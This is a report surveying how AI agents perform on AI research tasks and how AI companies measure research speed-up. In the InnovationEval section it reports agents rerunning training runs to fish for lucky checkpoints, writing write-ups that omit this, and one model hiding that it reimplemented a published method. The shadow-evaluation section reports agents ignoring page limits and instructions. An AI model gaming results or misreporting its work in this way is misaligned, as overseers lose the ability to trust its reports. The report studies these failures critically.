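| 10²⁴, predicted | 2.233 | 2.248 | 0.66 |
| 10²⁶, predicted | 2.086 | 2.103 | 0.50 |

The new recipe beats the old one in all three tests, by much more than the seed noise in the speedrun. Someone who tested only the smallest size would expect it to save a third of the compute. But the multiplier falls with each larger test, and the curves cross at about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. At 10²⁶, the new recipe would need twice as much compute as the old one to reach the same loss.

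The three tests cost about $440 for both recipes together. A fourth, at 10²¹ operations, would cost another $4,000 and show that the new recipe's advantage had gone. The crossing point is much harder to predict. If the new recipe's loss at 10²⁰ had been just 0.005 lower, a curve through its first and third points would put the crossing at 6 × 10²¹, about seven times the original estimate. It is therefore safer to increase compute about tenfold at a time, testing at each step, than to extrapolate all the way to a frontier model.

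### How much past progress depended on scale

The history of language models gives some idea of how often multipliers change with model size. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to trace that gain to particular inventions.

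They first took a small Transformer and replaced its modern parts with older ones, such as the activation function, the normalization and the optimizer. Each time, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed validation loss. Most parts had a multiplier below 2. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, gave 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. With published estimates for mixture-of-experts networks (which use only some of their parameters for each token), better data and better tokenizers, the total was

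7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

which is far below 22,000.

The group then trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of similar sizes, to see whether the gains grew with scale. The value of α was 0.093 for a modern Transformer, 0.089 for one with older parts, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The newer parts therefore hardly changed the slope, whereas switching from the LSTM to a Transformer made it steeper. The Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM rose from 7.9 to 29 as the target loss fell.

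The other gain that grew with scale came from a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 is to increase parameters and data in equal proportion. For 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical compute budget in 2023, the group extrapolates a gain of 352 times from the Transformer, 3.7 times from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 times from everything else, or about 3,360 times in total. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of that gain.

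The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. The group extrapolated from tiny models across about five powers of ten. If the difference in slope between the LSTM and the Transformer were 25% smaller, the total would be 485, and if it were 25% larger, the total would be 35,860. Few people have tuned LSTMs at larger sizes, so better settings might also narrow the gap. However, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in all of these variations. The group may even have underestimated their share, because it counted mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that estimate mixture-of-experts gains of 7 and 20 times, both growing with compute.

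### The follow-up on the speedrun

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, compared these results with the NanoGPT speedrun. The contest's speed-up of about 30 times is a factor of about 1.6 a year when spread over the seven years since GPT-2 appeared in 2019. The contest itself took less than two years, so this rate depends on treating its starting point as a 2019 design.

The earlier experiments had implied a similar rate, a factor of 1.58 a year, for models trained with about 10¹⁸ operations. Some of that agreement is probably a coincidence, because for 2019 to 2023, the years that both estimates cover, the experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain and the speedrun's rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun improvements fit the contest too closely or don't work on larger models, and that the experiments missed some real inventions.

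The speedrun's gains were similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger on the small model, so most of the changes keep their value in a model twelve times as large. None clearly became more valuable with scale, as the Transformer did. Some changes, such as a learning-rate adjustment, help only at one size, and Gundlach's colleague Zachary Brown calls these scale-specific.

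### What a search on small models can miss

The changes that agents find most easily, such as tuned constants and schedules, are also the most likely to work at only one model size. Karpathy's changes did carry over from 12 layers to 24, but the gap to a frontier model is much larger. Context-First DeltaNet lost most of its lead in retrieval between 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Developers can catch these failures by testing at larger sizes before the final run.

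Researchers are less likely to notice the opposite mistake, rejecting an idea that would have helped a large model, because nobody retests ideas that the search has discarded. A search on tiny models could have recognised the Transformer, which was already several times as efficient as the LSTM at that size. It would probably have rejected the Chinchilla rule, which calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the rule reduces the compute needed by about 1% at 10¹⁹ operations, by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ and by a factor of 3.4 at 10²². With 1.3 × 10²² operations, the rule it replaced would train about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule would train about 10 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. Later researchers traced the older rule's error partly to the small models in the original experiments.

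Post-training searches may have the same problem, since a small model that almost never succeeds at a task can learn little from reinforcement learning. Forethought considers it likely that these methods gain more at larger scale, though nobody has properly measured how the gain changes with scale. An agent in PostTrainBench might therefore be right to avoid reinforcement learning on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but its choice would be weak evidence of what works on a frontier model.

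A search loop could look for gains that grow with scale by rerunning each near miss with a tenth of the compute. This adds at most 10% to the compute used for the trials. If the change does much worse in the smaller run, its multiplier may be rising with scale, and it is worth testing at a larger size. Two noisy results are weak evidence of a trend, so this would only help to choose what to test next.

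### Muon's path to large models

Some discoveries on small models have carried over well to large ones. After Muon's success in the speedrun, the Chinese company Moonshot adapted it for larger models by adding weight decay and adjusting the size of each parameter's update, as *MuonAll* (2025) describes. Moonshot first tested it at large scale on Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. Moonshot trained Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens, which took about 10²³ operations. It later used a variant called MuonClip for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. By June 2026, optimizers of this kind had begun to replace AdamW in large-model training, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026).

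Researchers still disagree about how much compute Muon saves. Moonshot found that it was twice as efficient as AdamW from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues compared tuned optimizers and found that Muon's efficiency multiplier fell from 1.4 at 130 million parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. Qiu and colleagues measured a multiplier of about 1.4 at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion, but only when they adjusted the settings correctly for each size. With the wrong adjustment, the advantage quickly vanished.

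A multiplier can therefore shrink because the larger model had poor settings, even if the method still works. Poor settings may not fully explain the low figure from Wen and colleagues, who also trained with up to eight times the usual amount of data per parameter. None of these three comparisons goes beyond 1.5 billion parameters. Kimi K2 shows that Muon works at a trillion parameters, but measuring how much compute it saves at that scale would require a second run with AdamW.

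### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Qiu and colleagues chose their settings with an extension of the maximal update parameterization, or µP. Each output of a layer is a sum over its inputs. In a wider layer, the effects of an update add up over more inputs, so a learning rate that suits a narrow network can make a wide one unstable. µP adjusts the learning rate so that each step changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width.

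For Adam, µP divides the learning rate by the same factor that width grows by. If 0.008 works best at a width of 512, µP gives 0.001 at 4,096. Muon already controls the strength of its updates, so its learning rate for a square matrix can stay the same as width grows. Qiu and colleagues also found that weight decay should be roughly inversely proportional to width.

At the prices in the table, fifty tuning runs cost $120 at 100 million parameters, compared with $1.2 million at 10 billion. The transfer isn't perfect, since the best learning rate still changed with width for some optimizers until the researchers added further corrections. µP also can't make a gain hold at large scale if the change's curve is flatter than the baseline's. But it removes one cause of failure at large scale, which makes the remaining differences easier to interpret.

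### How companies divide their computing

AI companies can afford much larger proxy tests than most outside researchers. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The estimate for MiniMax falls to 12.2% if one family of models, Hailuo, is excluded.

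Some of the remaining spending went to synthetic data and to models that the companies never released, rather than to experiments like those described here. These figures are also shares of spending. Experiments usually use GPUs less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of operations was probably higher.

At 10 billion parameters, $1 million buys only 41 training runs, but 1% of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside its final runs would pay for about 1,900. A company with that budget could repeat a search as long as Karpathy's at that size, and could also find changes that help only larger models. Whether computing limits the overall pace of research is a separate question.

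More recent figures mostly separate research from serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between the two in 2025. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI companies regularly report how they allocate their computing, and it published a snapshot of its own allocation. The company estimated that AI-driven work used about 12% of its research and development computing during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

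## Testing agents on whole research projects

In a speed contest, people have already chosen the question, the starting program and the scoring method, so an agent only has to improve its score. Researchers usually have to decide which question is worth months of work, design experiments that could answer it, work out what the results mean, and recognise when to abandon an approach. Agents that can't do these things may still save a research team a lot of engineering work, but they can't run a project by themselves.

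METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, was an early direct comparison of agents with researchers. Both groups worked on the same seven research-engineering problems with the same hardware. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The models behind those agents are long out of date, but METR saw the same quick early gains and later plateau on the speedrun in 2026. RE-Bench left out much of a researcher's job because every problem came with a score to optimize. Several tests from the second half of 2026 cover more of that job.

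### Rediscovering a published method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that people have recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first round. The published method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had to improve on a strong existing method, with 3,000 GPU-hours (300 times what PostTrainBench allows) and no internet access.

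Neither method came close to matching SDPO's gain over the baseline. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it made training much slower. When training times were similar and only improvements within the task's rules were counted, it achieved 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable's method brought no improvement.

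The agents' write-ups gave a much better impression. When they stopped making progress, both agents reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. Fable's notes describe these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some metrics, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the published work behind them. Most individual statements were true, so a reader would have had to check the training runs to find the problem, which takes up some of the time an automated researcher is supposed to save.

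By the time Epoch finished the study, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models only had to implement the method, and they still didn't match its results, so a lack of ideas can't be the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It never mentioned the method in its write-up, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several experiments went badly.

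SDPO is a demanding standard because it worked well enough to publish. Many human projects use 3,000 GPU-hours without producing anything comparable, and the people who succeed can read the literature while they work. A single method is also a small sample. The result for Fable 5 may understate what Anthropic's models can do, since Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities on frontier AI research. It is unclear how much this mattered, because the same model led Prime Intellect's runs on the speedrun.

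### Shadow evaluations

InnovationEval gave the agents a score to improve, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without one. The researchers took the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers and had an agent investigate it and write its own paper, which the original authors then graded. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

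Ordinary peer review would have been easier to arrange, and AI-written papers have already passed it. In 2025, a system called AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But review decisions are inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues note that when the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Generating papers is also cheap, so a developer can submit many weak ones. If each has a 10% chance of getting in, submitting twenty gives an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, and the developer does not have to disclose the rejections.

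One of the two questions was about the characters, or personas, that a language model can take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, a GPU budget and full access to the web. The original authors posed the question but gave no hints about promising approaches.

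Both authors rejected the papers they graded. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper received a 2 and the detector paper a 1. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called its experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen objected that the agent behind the detector paper had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and then concluded that no such signal could work. The highest individual mark was 3 out of 4, for the originality of the personas paper.

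The engineering went much better. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents got around nearly every technical problem, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, and they also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. The authors thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own first ideas, and they found a few minor results interesting. One concerned the known effect that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

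### Where the projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures from the logs. The first was poor judgment about what a publishable result needs. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and treated the outcome as settled. The second was that the agents showed little creativity in responding to criticism. When a reviewer questioned the basis of an experiment, they narrowed the claim or added a caveat instead of designing a better experiment.

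The third failure, and probably the most damaging, was that the agents didn't start again. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, because the first one it tried had given some positive results. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that what it had failed to build was impossible. A person with that much time left would probably have tried something else first, but the setup encouraged the agent's choice to some extent, since it had to submit a paper and couldn't simply report that it had failed.

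Fourth, the agents managed their resources badly. They spent $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000 available for the model, and one declared its project finished seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Finally, the agents strayed from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them, and one agent never used the paid reviewing tool it was given.

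The agents received repeated warnings that their papers were weak. Each could send its draft to a separate copy of the model that saw only the paper and reviewed it like a conference referee. This reviewer rejected the personas paper in all four rounds and the detector paper in all ten, and raised many of the same objections as the human graders. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated all of them as about equally important. The agents also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that recommended acceptance.

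Developers could use the verdicts of a reliable reviewer of this kind as a reward in reinforcement learning. But these two papers can't show whether the reviewer is reliable, because both deserved rejection. The reviewer was right 14 times out of 14, and so would a program that rejects every paper have been. The obvious next test is to include some good papers.

To check whether the model or the software had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Sol found a real dataset with the right kind of change, a clear improvement, but its experiments were again too small and its paper contained nothing new. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. By the time it began to scale up a promising method, it had spent most of the money.

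Two questions and three main runs are very little evidence, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. One of the core researchers was also an author of one of the original papers, and several acknowledge that they are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. The original authors also used far more time and computing power than the agents did. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the agents left much of their budget unused. That is true of the money for the model, but the argument is less convincing for GPUs, on which the personas agent spent $392 of its $500. Still, the main complaints were about the choice of data and the reasoning, which more GPUs wouldn't have fixed.

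### Designing experiments without writing code

In a whole project, it can be hard to tell whether an agent had a bad idea or wrote bad code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The model being tested describes experiments in words and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs all the code. Human experts work with the same coding agent and may not use AI to design or interpret experiments. This measures one part of what researchers call taste: knowing which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them.

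The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning models and predicting human preferences. The details are secret, so that future models can't learn the answers. Each attempt may use one H100 for 40 hours, within a limit of 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. The main measure is a compute multiplier:

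compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach a score / model's GPU-hours to reach the same score

where the score is the final one of whichever did worse. If the expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The experiments run one after another, so this means finishing in half the time on the same GPU. It doesn't mean that the model could do the work with half of a large cluster.

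The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, equivalent to matching the expert after about 17 of the 40 hours. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary. But the 95% interval for the multiplier runs from 1.15, barely better than the best expert, to 4.37. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of tasks, because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. The overall multiplier is a geometric mean, so a tenfold change on one of the eight tasks would change it by a factor of 10^(1/8), or about 1.3.

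The baseline was strict in one respect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared a model's average over several attempts with the best expert's result. But they designed the tasks to be scored quickly and with little noise, which favours the kind of work agents already do well.

### Two rates of progress from the same runs

Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months, while their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months. The two rates come from the same runs but differ because progress slows down during a run. For example, an expert might reach 95% of their final score after 20 hours and need another 20 for the last 5%. A model that reaches 95% after 40 hours then has a multiplier of 20/40, or 0.5. A slightly better model that reaches 100% in the same time has a multiplier of 1, which is twice as high even though its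 result is only about 5% better.

Which rate matters depends on what limits research. A company that is short of GPUs gains a lot from getting the same result in half the time. If it needs results its researchers can't reach, the slower rate is the better guide.

The models rarely did anything original. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 classify 540 final submissions by how they related to published work. Some only tuned a known recipe, others combined known components or modified one, and none contained an invented component. A search through about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs found no inventions either. The human experts didn't invent anything either, as 20% of their submissions tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified one. Combining known methods is probably sensible with 40 GPU-hours and a score to raise, so the absence of inventions is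 weak evidence about whether the models could invent something on a longer project.

People and models differed more clearly in how they handled noise. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, people in the strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied between identical training runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time, and it seldom stopped a run early because the idea looked bad.

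Research also involves predicting results, because a researcher who can foresee an outcome doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the study, given the earlier results from the same run. The crudest prediction is that the next score will equal the last one. Models have closed about half the gap between that prediction's error and the error that randomness in training makes unavoidable. At the current rate, they would close 90% of the gap in October 2030, which is far slower progress than a doubling every three months would suggest.

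### Taking away the score

Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four of the tasks without showing the model its scores. They told it that its submission would be scored on hidden data, but not how. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their own scores and would presumably have done worse without them.

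Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that it expected to resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that part often predicted its scores on the hidden data poorly. Most research projects involve choosing a good measure of progress, and the newer model was visibly better at this here.

### METR's tasks of judgment

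METR has reported a similar split between checkable work and judgment. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's original plot, time horizons doubled every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's own researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

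Designing an evaluation is closer to choosing a research question than any task in the other tests. In TasteVal and InnovationEval the model was given the problem, and even the shadow evaluations started from a question that experts had thought worth asking. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the choice of what to research directly, on a small scale. The model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50%, so Fable 5 had a little over a third of the human advantage over chance. With 92 pairs, the standard error of its score is about 5 points, so it probably did better than guessing, but not by much. Researchers can also be wrong about which proposal will succeed, and nobody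 carried out the proposals to check.

The estimated doubling time for time horizons is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for models, so a model that can do the shorter ones can usually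 do the longer ones.

A long horizon on benchmark tasks also doesn't mean that a model can work that long on a real project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the tasks comparable models complete inside OpenAI. Unlike benchmark tasks, which have to be self-contained, tasks inside a company are often unclear and depend on other people's work.

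### How the results fit together

The same kind of model can beat experts in one of these tests and fail badly in another. Much of the difference comes from whether the agent can see a trustworthy score and how new the result has to be.

| Test | Score the agent can check | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Yes | Matching an expert, usually by combining known methods | 2.3 times as efficient (Opus 5.5) |
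| TasteVal, four tasks without scores | No | The same | 0.54 times as efficient (Opus 5.0) |
| InnovationEval | Yes | A new method as good as a published one | 15% of the gain (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Shadow evaluations | No | A paper good enough for a top conference | Two rejections (Opus 4.8) |

The models differ too, but that can't be the whole explanation. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, with a wide interval. It was therefore close to the best expert when it had a clear problem and a score. Without a score or a promising direction, it didn't come near a publishable paper.

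Another weakness across the tests is that agents often misjudge how much an experiment has shown. In the shadow evaluations, they abandoned ideas after small tests. On TasteVal, Fable 5.1 rarely reran an experiment, and in InnovationEval, both agents used repeated runs to find a lucky score. Agents in Prime Intellect's speedrun study handled noise much better, perhaps because their instructions contained an estimate of it and a rule for accepting a record. If so, better instructions could correct part of this weakness. But when Kirgis and colleagues added instructions, such as a minimum time for exploration, to counter their agents' habits, the agents mostly ignored them.

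### Which findings newer models could overturn

The InnovationEval figure is probably the easiest to overturn, because the task has a clear score and results on such tasks have been improving quickly. In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its results on a low-budget version of the speedrun. But Epoch can't just run newer models on SDPO and compare their scores with the old 15%, since those models may remember the paper. It needs another method, published too recently for the models to know.

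Some of the failures in the shadow evaluations also look temporary. Developers can train an agent to track its time and keep to a page limit, or have an ordinary program handle both. More reasoning also helped, even within one model. In an earlier version of the experiment, Opus 4.8 ran without extended reasoning and produced papers so much worse that Kirgis and colleagues never sent them to the graders. The researchers plan to repeat the study with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

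Agents' poor judgment has lasted longer. METR (2026) reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that had defeated every public model it had tested, yet chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. In September, METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores of any model on Epoch's general index of capabilities. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

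A few more tasks could bring TasteVal's 2.3 down to about 1, while a newer model could raise it quickly. If it kept doubling every three months, a model released six months after Opus 5.5 would reach about 9. Even that wouldn't contradict the shadow evaluations, because a model can be nine times as efficient at answering a well-posed question and still be poor at choosing which question to ask. A stronger sign of change would be a shadow evaluation in which the original authors accept the agent's paper, ideally after grading it blind alongside human papers.

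Such tests take a lot of work to repeat. Each shadow evaluation needs an unpublished paper and authors who will share its question and spend days grading. Once the paper is public, later models may know the answer. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours building each TasteVal task and have to keep the tasks secret. In June, METR's tasks were already too easy to set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. Researchers can quickly test dozens of models on a new benchmark with automatic scoring, so evidence about checkable work will probably keep accumulating much faster than evidence about whole projects.

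## Measuring the speed-up inside AI companies

AI companies can watch what happens when their own researchers use agents every day, which no benchmark reproduces. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of what they saw. Their figures cover four different things:

| Measure | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Code produced | Lines of code merged per engineer | Whether anyone needed the code, and all work other than coding |
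| Tasks completed | Share of requests that an agent fulfils | How much each task mattered, and work that nobody gives to agents |
| Researcher uplift | A researcher's output with AI, divided by the output without it | Limits other than labour, such as computing |
| Rate at which models improve | Points gained per year on an index of benchmarks | The cause of a change, and abilities that benchmarks don't test |

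Different measures can give very different figures for the same company. At Anthropic, engineers merged eight times as much code in 2026 as in 2024, researchers estimated that they got four times as much done, and the models improved about twice as fast. All three figures could be true. The rate of model improvement is closest to what most people want to know, but as METR noted in its study of expenditure horizons, it lags because an improvement can only be seen once it is in a finished model.

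### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers everyone in the company's research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. By mid-August, agents there ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The figure adds up the running time of all agents, including those started by other agents, and equals 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. Hours spent on failed experiments count as much as hours that lead to improvements.

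The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. In November, OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported a median of $2,400. Running time and spending are inputs, so they measure how much researchers rely on agents but not how much they benefit. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot.

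Task success rates are more informative. According to the November report, agents in October completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models.

The effect on a researcher's time depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to start from scratch if the attempt fails. With a success rate of 23%, the average time is

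0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours

so the agent saves hardly anything. At 46%, the average is 2.1 hours and the work goes 1.4 times as fast. At 79%, it goes 2.7 times as fast. A failed attempt may still contain useful code, and the researcher can do something else while the agent works, so the real savings could be larger.

In the September report, OpenAI judged success with an agentic classifier, an AI system that examined each session. It measured difficulty by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. OpenAI counted only tasks whose true outcome it could determine. If those tasks are also easier, as the tests of whole projects suggest, the success rates are too high for research work in general. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and they may choose harder ones as the models improve. The rising success rate would then understate the progress.

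People still helped with much of this work. Between January and July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Sol's post-training of Luna fits that description. Because the definition allows for human help, the announcement is consistent with a success rate below 50% on much shorter tasks that agents did alone.

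Researchers at OpenAI posted fewer questions in one of the company's main technical support channels, and one team ended its office hours. This suggests that agents now solve many of the small infrastructure problems that used to hold up experiments, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much time this saves.

### Anthropic's account

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's code base in May. Before February 2025, the share had been a few per cent. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines without regard to quality.

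Anthropic also measured Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding problems, which was 76% in May, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the user didn't have to correct the agent. The 76% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because the companies sort tasks differently.

In a test that Anthropic repeats for each new model, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. As with GPU kernels, the gain depends on how slow the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating the gain as a speed-up of real training.

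Anthropic also tested its models' research judgment, using 129 moments from January to March 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A judge model, given the outcome of each session, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the person's choice in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. But at 127 other moments, when the person's next step had been strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. So the models may be useful for a second opinion, but the test doesn't show that they choose better than researchers overall.

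One of Anthropic's examples shows why completed work can be a poor guide to uplift. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. No one would have spent four years on it, though, so the benefit to Anthropic was the value of fewer errors, which could be far less than the value of four years of an engineer's work.

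Tom's Hardware points out that all of these figures are self-reported and unaudited.

### Asking researchers how much faster they are

Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true factor to be somewhat lower.

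Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted that the uplift was fourfold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, read strictly, a fourfold uplift means Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Greenblatt considered this very unlikely. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year.

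A randomized trial from 2025 gives good reason to distrust such polls. METR recruited experienced open-source developers working on their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) states that tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them faster. They estimated the gain at about 20%, according to Thomas Kwa of METR.

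The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about agents in 2026. How far the developers misjudged their own speed is more relevant. They thought they worked 1.2 times as fast with AI but actually worked 0.84 (1/1.19) times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.4. If Anthropic's researchers made the same error, their fourfold uplift would really be a little under threefold. There is no particular reason to expect the same error, and some of the developers in the trial had little experience with AI tools.

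Randomized trials of this kind have since become hard to run. Kwa writes that developers now want to use AI so much that METR couldn't measure their uplift by random assignment. In a METR survey, engineers and researchers self-reported an uplift of around 2.

### From merged code to researcher uplift

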